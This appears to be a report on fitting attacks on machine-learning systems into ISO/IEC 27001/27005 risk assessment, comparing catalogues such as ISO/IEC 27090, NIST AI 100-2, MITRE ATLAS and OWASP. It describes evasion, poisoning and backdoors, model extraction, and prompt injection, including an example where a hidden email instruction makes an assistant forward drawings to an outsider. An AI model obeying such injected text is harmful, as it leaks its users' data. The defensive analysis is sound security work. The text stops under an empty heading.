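# Threat modelling for AI security testing under the ISO/IEC 27000 standards and AI risk management frameworks

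## Information security management and attacks on machine learning

Information security management is the work of deciding which information an organisation must protect, what could go wrong with it, and which protective measures to put in place. An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation formally manages information security risk. ISO/IEC 27001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the international standard that sets the requirements for an ISMS. An organisation can ask an independent certification body to confirm that it meets these requirements.

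Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, so an attacker can tamper with that data or manipulate the model's inputs without breaking into any computer system. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) dates the surge in AML research to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that such attacks were a realistic threat.

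The two fields share many terms, such as "threat", "attacker", "risk" and "test", but often use them differently. A security manager may learn from an AML paper that an attack succeeds in most attempts and still not know what to enter in the ISMS risk register.

### The ISO/IEC 27001 cycle

A hypothetical engineering firm illustrates the steps. It passes every email attachment through a filter whose trained model labels each file harmless or malicious. The firm's most valuable information is its archive of technical drawings.

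The cycle starts with scope. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 (ISO, 2022) requires an organisation to identify the internal and external issues that affect its ISMS and the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and then to set the boundaries of the system (clause 4.3). When setting them, it must consider the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of other organisations. If a vendor trained the filter's model and sends monthly updates, the firm has such a dependency, even though the vendor does all of this work off the firm's premises.

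The firm next sets its risk criteria, which are the first part of clause 6.1.2. Before assessing any particular risk, it decides which risks it will accept and how it will carry out its assessments. It might rate consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and treat any risk that scores above 12. ISO prescribes no scale or formula, but it does require repeated assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so two assessors who look at the same filter should not reach different ratings merely because they interpret a 3 differently.

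The rest of clause 6.1.2 covers the assessment itself:

- The organisation identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope (roughly: that the wrong people read it, that someone corrupts it, that it is missing when needed). It also names an owner for each risk, a person or unit with the authority to manage it.
- It analyses each risk by estimating the consequences, assessing the "realistic likelihood" and combining the two into a level of risk.
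- It evaluates the levels against the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

Suppose the firm identifies the risk that ransomware arrives in an attachment and encrypts the drawings. It rates the consequence 5 and the likelihood 3, which gives a risk level of 15. The risk then goes to treatment under clause 6.1.3.

Risk treatment means choosing an option and then the controls that carry it out. A control is any measure, technical or organisational, that changes a risk. The organisation first determines which controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A, the reference list at the back of the standard, to make sure that it has overlooked nothing. ISO adds in notes that organisations may design their own controls or take them from any source, and that Annex A is not exhaustive. An organisation that instead starts from Annex A and ticks off entries will tend to miss any attack for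 which the annex has no obvious entry.

The firm records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and states why each is included, whether it is in place, and why any Annex A control was left out. The firm then draws up a treatment plan. The risk owners must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment.

The organisation then runs the system under Clause 8, which includes further rounds of assessment and treatment. Clause 9 covers monitoring and measurement, internal audit, and review by top management. In an internal audit, the organisation checks whether it follows its own rules and those of the standard, and whether the system works in practice. Under Clause 10, which covers improvement, the organisation corrects anything that fails to conform, removes the cause, and starts the next round of assessment from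 what it has learned.

### The companion standards and their editions

ISO/IEC 27001 is short, and most of the practical advice is in other documents. ISO (2026) sorts them by function in the new ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the family. ISO/IEC 27002, listed under candidate controls, describes the controls in Annex A of 27001 at length and gives guidance on implementing them. ISO/IEC 27004 and 27005 are listed as help with fulfilling the requirements. Organisations use 27004 for the monitoring and measurement required under clause 9.1 of 27001, and its scope includes the effectiveness of the ISMS and of individual processes and controls (ISO, 2016). ISO/IEC 27005 is the guide to managing information security risk. This makes it the closest in the family to threat modelling, which means working out what could attack a particular system, how, and with what effect. 27002, 27004 and 27005 are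 all guidance, and only 27001 contains requirements for an ISMS.

JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a status report by a Japanese foundation that follows the responsible committee, lists no revision stage for the 2022 editions of 27001 and 27002 as of December 2025. The only change to 27001 since 2022 is a February 2024 amendment on climate change, which ISO applied to all its management system standards. The October 2022 edition of 27005 is still current, but ISO (2026) registered a preliminary work item for a successor, the earliest stage of development, on 9 July 2026.

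The measurement guide, 27004, is the oldest of the set: the published edition dates from 2016 and supports the 2013 edition of 27001. JIPDEC reports that the committee approved a correction in 2022 to update the references, but ISO never issued it. A full replacement is now at the draft stage, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27004* (2026) is open for public comment in Germany until 15 September 2026.

The most awkward change for vocabulary is that the sixth edition of ISO/IEC 27000, published in July 2026, describes itself as "no longer a terminology document". The 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27001 and 27005 still refer readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for definitions without naming an edition, and under ISO's rules an undated reference means the latest one. According to JIPDEC, the committee made the change because its members had come to believe that they could revise definitions only in ISO/IEC 27000, and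 the terms were becoming outdated as a result. The committee planned an annex of shared definitions to fill the gap, but the contents list of the published edition shows no annex. The best place to find ISO's current meaning of "threat" or "vulnerability" is clause 3 of ISO/IEC 27005:2022.

ISO (2022) defines a threat as a potential cause of an information security incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation, and a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that can be exploited. An attacker is a risk source, which is any element that can give rise to risk. Risk sources can be human, such as a thief, environmental, such as a flood, or technical, and human ones can act with or without intent. Two notes in the same clause matter for machine learning. The first is that controls may not always have the effect that people assume. The second is that residual risk can contain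 unidentified risk, so an owner who accepts the residual risk of the mail filter also accepts attacks that the assessors never thought of.

### Finding risks from events and from assets

Before 2022, the guidance in ISO/IEC 27005 had the assessor list assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences, in that order. The 2022 edition offers two approaches instead. The full clause is available only by purchase, and the fullest open description is a summary, PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*. PECB is a company that trains and certifies people on the standard.

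In the event-based approach, the assessor starts at a high level with risk sources and their aims, and asks how they could achieve those aims through the organisation and the parties around it. The assessor then uses the resulting strategic scenarios to judge how severe the consequences would be. In the asset-based approach, the assessor starts with particular assets and their threats and vulnerabilities, and builds operational scenarios detailed enough to estimate likelihood and choose a treatment. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand adoption of the text, supports this distinction by placing strategic scenarios under the first approach and operational ones under the second.

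*EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), an open method from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, uses the same two terms and shows how the two levels fit together. A strategic scenario contains one or more attack paths from the attacker to the goal. Some paths run through suppliers or partners, because an attacker prefers the route of least effort. Each path leads to an operational scenario, a chain of elementary actions on the systems involved, which the participants rate for likelihood.

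For the engineering firm, the event-based work might find that an extortion gang wants money, that the drawings are worth paying for, and that a subcontractor's mailbox is an easy way in. The asset-based work adds the steps of the attack. The gang takes over the mailbox, alters a malicious file until the filter's model labels it harmless, sends it, waits for an employee to open it, and spreads from the workstation to the archive. An AML result applies only to the second step, altering the file. It does not show whether a gang would make the effort, and it shows little about what happens after the file passes the filter.

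Either approach alone can miss the model. An assessor who works only from events may write "malware gets past the filter" and never ask how. One who works only from an asset inventory may find the filter listed as a software product and check whether its patches are up to date, which does not test how its model reacts to an altered file. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27005*, an independent commentary, lists four approaches in the standard, the other two being scenarios and the Annex A check. It says that using all four may be costly, but that there are advantages in looking at the same risks from several sides.

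### The main attacks on AI systems

The names below recur throughout the AML literature. The first five definitions follow Breier and colleagues, except that this report uses "model extraction" where they prefer "model stealing".

- *Evasion*: the attacker crafts an input that makes a finished model decide wrongly. Malware altered so that a classifier takes it for a legitimate program is one example, and an image altered to mislead object recognition is another.
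- *Data poisoning*: the attacker tampers with the training data in order to change the model's behaviour. In a targeted form, the trojan or backdoor, the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input.
- *Model extraction*: the attacker sends many queries to a model, records the answers, and trains a near-copy on them.
- *Membership inference*: the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be a secret if, say, all the records come from patients of one clinic.
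- *Model inversion*: the attacker reconstructs features of the data behind a model. With a person's name and access to a face recognition service, for instance, an attacker can recover a recognisable picture of the face.
- *Direct prompt injection*: a user of a language model types instructions that redirect it away from those of its developer.
- *Indirect prompt injection*: the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or document that the system will later retrieve. The user may be entirely innocent and never see them.

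Breier and colleagues built their list of attacks around classifiers, and it includes no close counterpart to prompt injection. Prompt injection became prominent after they wrote, with applications in which a language model reads its developer's instructions and outside content as one stream of text. Their list does include some attacks that a security manager will recognise, such as tampering with the stored model file or overloading a service with requests.

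AML researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, and in a black-box attack only its inputs and outputs. Extraction is normally a black-box attack, and membership inference and inversion can be too. A black-box attacker uses the service as a customer would, without a leaked password or a network intrusion, so each individual query looks legitimate in the logs.

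### Two meanings of "threat model"

In AML research, a threat model is the set of assumptions that a study makes about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A common way of writing down an evasion attack contains all three. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input that it labels correctly, and δ the change that the attacker makes. The attacker looks for a δ such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

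The inequality on the left is the attacker's goal, which any wrong answer satisfies. An attacker who needs one specific wrong answer *t* has the harder goal *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*. The bound ε defines the attacker's capability by limiting how far they may change the input. The attacker's knowledge of *f* may be complete, as in the white-box case, or limited to its answers to queries. Researchers state these assumptions so that others can compare results. A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker, and a defence that holds for one value of ε may fail for a slightly larger one.

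Security engineers use the same term for the result of analysing one system. *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial technology, describes threat modelling as a systematic way to identify and evaluate potential threats and to plan and prioritise countermeasures to protect a system's valuable assets. The analyst represents where threats come from, how an attack would unfold, what it would do and how likely it is. STRIDE, a widely used scheme from Microsoft, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Hasan and colleagues stress that attackers rarely touch an asset directly. Attackers work through other parts of the system, so controls must match those routes and weaknesses as well as the asset itself.

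Writers can use "threat modelling" in both senses without distinguishing them. Breier and colleagues, for example, use the heading "Threat Modelling for ML" to cover both early academic models of attacks on learning systems and Microsoft's practice of assessing threats while it develops software.

Suppose a paper on evading malware classifiers assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can add up to ten kilobytes to a malicious file, provided that the file still runs. The paper reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, of 90 per cent. This may be exemplary AML research. The table compares the paper's assumptions with what the engineering firm would need.

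| | In the paper | In the firm's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A malicious file receives the label "harmless" | The gang encrypts the drawings and demands payment |
| Knowledge | The complete model | Whatever the gang can learn by buying the same filter or sending it test messages |
| Capability | Ten added kilobytes | Altered files, a subcontractor's mailbox, a persuasive telephone call |
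| Route | The file goes straight into the model | Mail server, filter, employee, workstation, archive |
| Consequence | A wrong label | Days or weeks without drawings |
| Likelihood | Not considered; 90 of 100 attempts succeed | How often a gang would try, and how often the whole chain would hold |

The paper has a threat model only in the first sense. That is enough for a study of a model, but the firm has to protect an archive. It would be a mistake for the firm to copy the 90 per cent figure into the likelihood column of its own assessment.

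A firm can complete a STRIDE analysis and still have entries that nobody could test. For example, an entry for the filter that reads "tampering with input" does not specify what the attacker knows about the model or how much of the file the attacker may change.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how deep the mismatch goes. Breier and colleagues hold that existing risk frameworks do not extend naturally to machine learning because developers derive a model from data, whereas ordinary software follows a specification; the model's behaviour is not deterministic; and it has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. They add that a model's chance of a correct answer may be very high but never reaches 1, and that an attacker can try to lower it without anyone noticing. Hasan and colleagues, writing about finance, similarly argue that compliance with standards such as ISO 27001 gives a sound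 baseline but misses sophisticated attacks specific to a sector.

The criticism from finance applies better to organisations that treat Annex A as a checklist than to the procedure described in ISO/IEC 27001. ISO wrote the requirements to be generic. An organisation must identify its own risks and may take controls from any source, so clause 6 does not exclude data poisoning or prompt injection from an assessment. Breier and colleagues themselves recommend ISO/IEC 27005 as a way to make the risk analysis repeatable.

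The standards leave the content of a risk assessment to the organisation, and this content is difficult to supply for AI systems. A "realistic likelihood" is hard to give for an attack known mainly from laboratories. Results are hard to compare when the vendor replaces the model between two assessments. A risk owner may have to accept a residual risk that no available control removes. Standards bodies have begun to supply material, with ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems and, on AI risk more broadly, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For an organisation that already runs an ISMS, the practical question is what must change at each step of the cycle when the system contains a trained model.

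## Which AI assets and threats to add to a risk assessment

An assessor who starts from assets can find threats only to the assets they have listed. If the engineering firm lists its mail filter only as a software product, it has nowhere to record that an outsider could tamper with the samples the vendor uses to train the filter's model.

An AI-specific asset is anything of value that an organisation holds or depends on because one of its systems contains a model. Some of these assets are used to build the model, some steer it while it runs, and others are its inputs or outputs. The mail filter has only a few of these assets. Suppose the firm also buys an assistant that runs on a hosted language model. The assistant summarises incoming email, searches the project files for answers, remembers earlier conversations, and can draft and send replies. This makes it an agent. *Adversarial Machine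 Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an agent as a software system that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function), and feeds the result into the next prompt.

### What a conventional inventory leaves out

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists an inventory of information and associated assets as a control, so most organisations with an ISMS have one. The table shows where in that inventory AI-specific assets tend to go unnoticed.

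| Asset | Usual entry | What the entry hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Project files, or nothing once training ends | A few altered samples can change how the model behaves later |
| Test data | Project files | Whoever alters the tests can make a bad model pass |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Part of a software package | A stolen copy lets an attacker prepare white-box attacks in private |
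| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A setting in the application | One changed sentence can redirect the assistant |
| Retrieved data and its search index | The source documents only | Anyone who can write to a source can put text in front of the model |
| Agent memory | Application data | A false entry can affect every later conversation |
| Inputs and outputs, including logs | Network traffic or log files | Staff paste secrets into prompts, and other programs act on the answers |

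Retrieved data is the easiest of these to underrate, because the firm already protects the original documents. Vassilev and colleagues describe Phantom, an attack framework in which an attacker can pursue several different aims by adding a single crafted document to the collection that a model searches. Access rights on the originals control who can read them, so they do little to stop a supplier who is supposed to send documents in from sending a crafted one.

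The next step is to record who is responsible for each asset. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a free guide from the application-security non-profit OWASP, distinguishes three ways of obtaining a model. An organisation that uses a hosted model is still responsible for securing its application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. One that runs a model from an outside source also has to protect the integrity of the model file and keep it patched. One that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, the pipeline and the decision to release. Real products often mix all three, so the Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component. The engineering firm would have one set of duties for the filter, which it runs on its own mail server, and another for the assistant. Training data that only the vendor holds still belongs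 in the assessment as a dependency, even if the firm can only ask the vendor about it.

A useful answer from the vendor would include the model's history. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a specification for the computing platforms that host AI. It includes support for a model bill of materials, a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). For incident response, a NIST workshop report stresses similar records, covering deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and third-party dependencies in detail, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

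### Whether a model's behaviour is an asset

An attacker who evades the mail filter changes nothing listed in the table. The weights are intact and the malicious file arrives as the attacker wrote it, but the filter labels it incorrectly. An inventory that lists only stored items therefore has no entry for evasion, one of the most studied attacks in AML.

The OWASP AI Exchange's definition of security covers unauthorised modification, including unwanted manipulation of a model's behaviour. Under this definition, that behaviour needs protection just as a database does.

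Listing a model's behaviour as an asset has drawbacks. The behaviour has no clear boundary because it results from the weights, the prompt and the retrieved text together. Nobody can describe it completely, and a vendor update can change it overnight. If the firm lists both the weights and the behaviour as assets, a single backdoor may appear in the register as two risks.

ISO/IEC 27005 separates business assets, meaning the information and processes that matter to an organisation, from the supporting assets they depend on. A firm can list an AI system's behaviour as a business asset if it describes that behaviour as a function people rely on, such as "the filter stops malicious attachments before they reach staff". The weights, training data and prompts are then supporting assets. Evasion and poisoning are then two ways to cause the same loss, which the firm counts once.

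The entry has to identify which wrong answers matter. The firm cares far more about malware labelled harmless than about an invoice labelled malicious, although enough blocked invoices would also harm the business. For the assistant, the function might be to act only on requests from the employee using it.

A model's behaviour can also need to be kept confidential, because model extraction lets an attacker use the model's outputs to build a copy. The main harm to the firm would be that a gang could practise attacks on its own copy of the filter, while the vendor would lose intellectual property.

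Testing can only partly support such an entry. The OWASP AI Exchange cautions that evaluation shows how a system behaves but doesn't prove that the behaviour is correct, and that the result depends on the data, threat model, model version and configuration. An entry that reads "detects malware reliably" without a version number will be out of date after the vendor's next monthly update.

### ISO/IEC 27090

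ISO/IEC 27090, the 27000 family's guide to attacks on AI systems, appeared on 14 October 2026. According to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), it covers security threats and compromises specific to AI systems, their consequences throughout the life cycle, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI, so it covers the engineering firm even though the firm trains no models. SC 27, the committee responsible for the standard, is also responsible for ISO/IEC 27001. The standard contains only guidance, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that following it creates no legal presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

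ISO sells the text, but the commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* gives a second-hand account of its structure:

- Clause 5 covers the application of information security to AI systems.
- Clause 6 describes the types of potential compromise.
- Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with one another.
- Annex A maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets.
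- Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.
- Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. The threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection, and output injection, in which a model's output carries something harmful into the program that receives it. Annex A is probably the best place to start for a firm with an asset list, because an assessor can look up the attacks that apply to a given asset, such as the training data.

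Most of the threats in ISO/IEC 27090 are methods of attack. ISO27001security complained about this while the text was still a draft, and an earlier version of its commentary questioned whether the "threats" were attacks, information risks, threat agents, incidents or something else. In ISO/IEC 27005, by contrast, a threat is a potential cause of an incident, and the attacker is a risk source. If the firm copies "data poisoning" into its register, it still has to add who would do it, against which data, and with what result. The entries in ISO/IEC 27090 therefore help most with operational scenarios and little with the strategic question of who would want to attack the firm.

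#### What it leaves to other guidance

The standard concentrates on deliberate attacks. According to ISO27001security, it largely disregards insiders at the organisations that build and use AI, and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power failures. It is also written from the system owner's viewpoint, with little on harm to users or third parties, and excludes attacks by AI systems on other AI systems.

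The titles of the drafts suggest that the focus narrowed over time. In May 2025 the committee's description still covered "security threats and failures", but the published title uses "threats and compromises". The German title of the final draft, in DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), still refers to *Fehler* (errors or failures).

A guide to AI-specific threats doesn't need to cover power cuts and software bugs, because an ordinary ISMS should already deal with them. But some accidents are specific to AI. A vendor's update can make the filter worse at recognising one type of file, or someone can build the assistant's search index with permissions that are too broad. Some insider risks are also specific to AI, such as those from a contractor who labels training samples. ISO/IEC 27005 includes technical causes and people without hostile intent among the risk sources, so the firm has to assess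 these cases even though ISO/IEC 27090 does not cover them.

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) does not fill this gap because it excludes failures that happen without an adversary. The companion privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27091, does list insider risk, according to ISO27001security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for future standards to cover not only attacks but also unintentional harm from failures and errors.

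#### Its link to the OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange reports that it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 through an official liaison. Its founder Rob van der Veer, who also works on the standard, had already told OWASP's board about the contribution in February 2025, in *OWASP's role in standardization*. The Exchange now says on its home page that it "shaped" the standard.

All these statements come from the contributor, and the draft's length limits how literally they can be taken. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) lists the version that went out for comment in April 2025 at 46 pages, so the committee can hardly have adopted 70 pages of material unchanged. Still, the two texts clearly overlap in origin, so a firm that has not bought the standard can reasonably begin with the free guide. For the same reason, the firm should not count the two as independent opinions where they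 agree on a threat.

### One attack in four catalogues

Besides ISO/IEC 27090 and the OWASP AI Exchange, the catalogues mentioned constantly in this field are MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains both ATLAS and ATT&CK. As Hasan and colleagues explain, ATT&CK catalogues the tactics, techniques and procedures that defenders have observed in real cyberattacks. ATLAS uses the same layout for attacks on AI systems and adds case studies of incidents and of demonstrations by researchers.

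| Catalogue | Sorts attacks by | Made for | Where indirect prompt injection appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Type of compromise, with an annex on assets and life-cycle stages | Organisations that develop or use AI | Under prompt injection |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Point of entry: input, development, or conventional weaknesses at runtime | Practitioners who select threats and controls for a system | Among the input threats, with links to controls |
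| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic (the attacker's aim at one step) and technique (the means) | Analysts and testers who follow an attack from start to finish | As a form of the technique "LLM Prompt Injection" |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of AI, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Authors of standards and guidance who need common terms | As NISTAML.015, under three different goals |

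Suppose an attacker emails the firm a hidden instruction to forward the latest drawings to an outside address, and the assistant reads the email to summarise it. The OWASP AI Exchange classifies this as an attack through the model's input and lists controls that might apply. In ATLAS, the injection is one step in a chain. The attacker first had to discover that the firm uses such an assistant, and after the injection the drawings still have to leave the network. This chain fits the operational scenarios of ISO/IEC 27005 well, since an assessor can estimate each step separately.

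The NIST entry is most useful for separating the consequences. Vassilev and colleagues call the capability behind the attack resource control, because the attacker controls something that the model reads, and they note that the victim is often the user. They then sort the possible results by what the attacker wants to violate:

- Availability: the injected text sets the model a long task before it may answer, or tells it that it may not use its search function.
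- Integrity: the model gives a false summary, hides certain sources, or carries out the attacker's task in place of the user's. In one variant it sends the same malicious email on to everyone in the user's contact list.
- Privacy: the model forwards emails to an inbox that the attacker controls, or persuades the user to reveal something and passes it on.

With a single register entry for "prompt injection", the firm would have to give the same rating to a slow assistant and the loss of its most valuable drawings, and would probably rate one of them inaccurately. It would be better to have at least three entries with the same attack method but different consequences.

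The NIST identifiers are labels for attacks, and counting them does not give the number of risks. Clean-label poisoning, for example, has one identifier but appears under both availability and integrity. The taxonomy also does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept, because Vassilev and colleagues consider this too dependent on context.

Anyone who copies identifiers into a register should also record the edition. The final edition of March 2025 is still current, but NIST issued a draft successor under a new number, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The abstract of the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is almost unchanged, except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems" in several places. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration refers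 to AI as super intelligence. The subject is the same, but a search for the usual term may miss the relevant passage.

Cross-references between catalogues are incomplete. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no published mapping between ISO/IEC 27090 and the two European standards on the same subject. The OWASP AI Exchange made mapping its content to NIST, ATLAS and ETSI a priority for 2026. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that OWASP, NIST and several other bodies have founded a forum, MOSAIC, to coordinate their work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes extending STIX and TAXII, the common format and protocol for exchanging threat information, so that existing tools can also share descriptions of poisoning and prompt injection. Until such work is finished, the firm can take the names in its register from one catalogue and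 note the other catalogues' identifiers beside them.

### STRIDE and a diagram with a model in it

A catalogue lists attacks on AI systems in general, so the firm can draw a data-flow diagram to find where they could occur in its own system. The diagram shows outside parties, processes, data stores, the flows between them, and trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. For the assistant, email flows from a supplier to a mailbox and then to the application. The application adds the system prompt and some retrieved documents, sends everything to the vendor's model, and acts on the answer.

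An analyst who applies STRIDE asks about its six categories at each element and finds a good deal:

- Spoofing: someone uses a stolen key to call the model in the firm's name.
- Tampering: someone edits the system prompt or a document in the index.
- Repudiation: the logs do not show which document led the assistant to send a reply.
- Information disclosure: the index returns a salary list to an employee who has no right to the original.
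- Denial of service: a flood of requests uses up the firm's quota.
- Elevation of privilege: an ordinary user gains administrator rights in the application.

This requires little knowledge of machine learning, but the malicious email from the previous example is harder to represent on the diagram. Its sender may be genuine, nobody alters it in transit, and it arrives in a mailbox meant to receive messages from strangers, so each flow works as intended. The attack succeeds because the model treats text from one of those flows as an instruction, which the diagram has no symbol to show.

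STRIDE's categories give an analyst little reason to think of prompt injection, although an analyst who already knows about it can fit it into them. Elevation of privilege is the best match because the sender gains the assistant's power to search files and send mail, but one could also defend tampering. When Hasan and colleagues linked STRIDE to ATT&CK, they also found that some techniques fell into several categories, and they settled such cases by "closest match plus analyst judgment".

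STRIDE misses other attacks for different reasons. Membership inference is a kind of information disclosure, but the system is meant to give each answer the attacker receives, and the leak appears only over many queries. Poisoning may happen months before the system exists, at a company that isn't on the system diagram. Hasan and colleagues also criticise STRIDE more generally for concentrating on internal components, which limits its use against external adversaries.

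Extensions for AI mostly add questions or enlarge the diagram. Microsoft's guidance *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019) tells analysts to assume that training data, and the party who supplies it, may be compromised. It also pairs attacks on models with familiar counterparts from software security. In STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani introduced in 2021, analysts examine each asset of the machine-learning life cycle for ways it could fail. The method also redefines the security properties behind STRIDE's six letters so that they apply to data and models. Mauri and Damiani demonstrated it on a use case, which shows that the method is workable but not how many more threats analysts find with it.

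The firm can get much of the benefit by adding two questions from the OWASP AI Exchange to its existing diagram. The first is which untrusted data or instructions can change the model's behaviour. The analyst marks every source of text that reaches the model and notes who can write to it, and the supplier's email stands out because an outsider writes it. The second is what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. The risk is much greater if the assistant uses a service account with access to the whole archive than if it has only the rights of the employee who asked. Adding the vendor's training pipeline to the diagram, even as a single box, at least shows where poisoning could occur.

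### Whether an existing ISMS already covers AI

Some security managers will reply that none of this needs special treatment. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI systems are IT systems.
2. ISO/IEC 27001 is technology-neutral and requires an organisation to assess the information security risks to everything in scope.
3. Therefore, an organisation that follows the standard will find the threats to its AI systems.

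The first two steps are largely right. A model runs on ordinary servers, where a stolen password is as dangerous as anywhere else. NIST acknowledged in a request for comments on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) that agents share some risks with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 27001 excludes no technology. Evasion falls within the clause if the firm has listed the filter's function as a business asset that protects the drawings, even though evasion might seem to harm no "information".

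Assessors can be required to identify risks without knowing enough to recognise them. An organisation can apply its method consistently, document every decision, and still leave prompt injection out of its risk assessment because none of its assessors had heard of it. An auditor with the same background may not notice the omission.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the first step of the argument but attaches a condition that contradicts the third. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), it reasoned that AI is in essence software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can help to mitigate some of its risks, provided there is specific guidance on how to apply them to AI. It also found gaps in the traceability of data and AI components and in measures of robustness, and noted that some aspects were still being researched and were too immature to standardise fully.

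Later work has begun to supply the missing guidance. ISO/IEC 27090 is one example, and the model bill of materials in ETSI's specification addresses traceability. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile adds AI considerations to each part of its existing Cybersecurity Framework, and Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* stresses that the profile does not replace the framework. NIST also received more than 80 substantive replies to its request for information on AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists, as its first lesson from them, extending the existing regime rather than building a new one. The replies argue for respondents' own positions, and organisations that would have to comply with a new regime have a reason to oppose it. Still, the replies show that respondents can prefer existing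 frameworks and also think those frameworks need additions.

If the first assessment misses prompt injection, an ISMS can add it after an incident, but only if somebody notices the incident. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop found that traditional monitoring of networks, endpoints and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in model behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. If the assistant forwards a drawing after reading a malicious email, the mail log shows an authorised account sending a message. The firm may record no incident, and its next assessment would then start from the same incomplete list. The workshop's finding is the judgement of practitioners, not a measured detection rate, but it makes waiting for incidents to reveal missing threats much harder to justify.

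ISO/IEC 27001 already requires competent people, and its Annex A includes a control on threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about threats. An organisation that takes both seriously would train its assessors in AML and consult a catalogue such as ATLAS. It would then find most of the threats in this section without any change to clause 6. This is a sound reason to keep the existing procedure, but the procedure still needs AI-specific knowledge from outside. For the engineering firm, the extra work is modest: a longer asset list, a check against at least one catalogue, and two more questions on the data-flow diagram.

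## Who attacks, with what knowledge and access

The engineering firm's asset list and diagram show where an attack on its mail filter or assistant could start, but not who would carry it out. An assessor needs to know this to judge how likely an attack is, and a tester needs it to decide what the simulated attacker may know and do. AML papers and ISO/IEC 27005 record different facts about attackers.

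### Two descriptions of an attacker

Many adversarial machine learning studies specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and add a query budget, which limits how often the attacker may query the model, or a share of the training data that the attacker controls. A grey-box attack falls between white-box and black-box attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes it as one in which the attacker knows more about some parts of the system than others.

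In ISO/IEC 27005, the attacker is a risk source. To judge whether a human risk source is dangerous, an assessor considers its motive, resources and opportunity to act.

| Property | AML threat model | Risk source |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for attacking | Absent; the goal stops at the model or its data | Motive, such as money or revenge |
| Money, skill and time | Usually absent; queries stand in for cost | Resources |
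| Relationship to the organisation | Implied by the assumed access | Opportunity, for example as a customer or supplier |
| Knowledge of the model | White-box, grey-box or black-box | No field of its own |
| Query budget | A number | No counterpart |
| Share of training data controlled | A percentage | No counterpart |
| Permitted change to an input | A limit such as ε | No counterpart |
| Intent | Always deliberate | Deliberate, careless or absent |

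A tester can't set up a test from a risk register entry such as "organised crime, well funded, wants money", because it doesn't show whether to work from a copy of the filter or only send it messages. If a test report says only "black-box, 1,000 queries", the risk owner can't tell who would make that effort.

### What practitioners report

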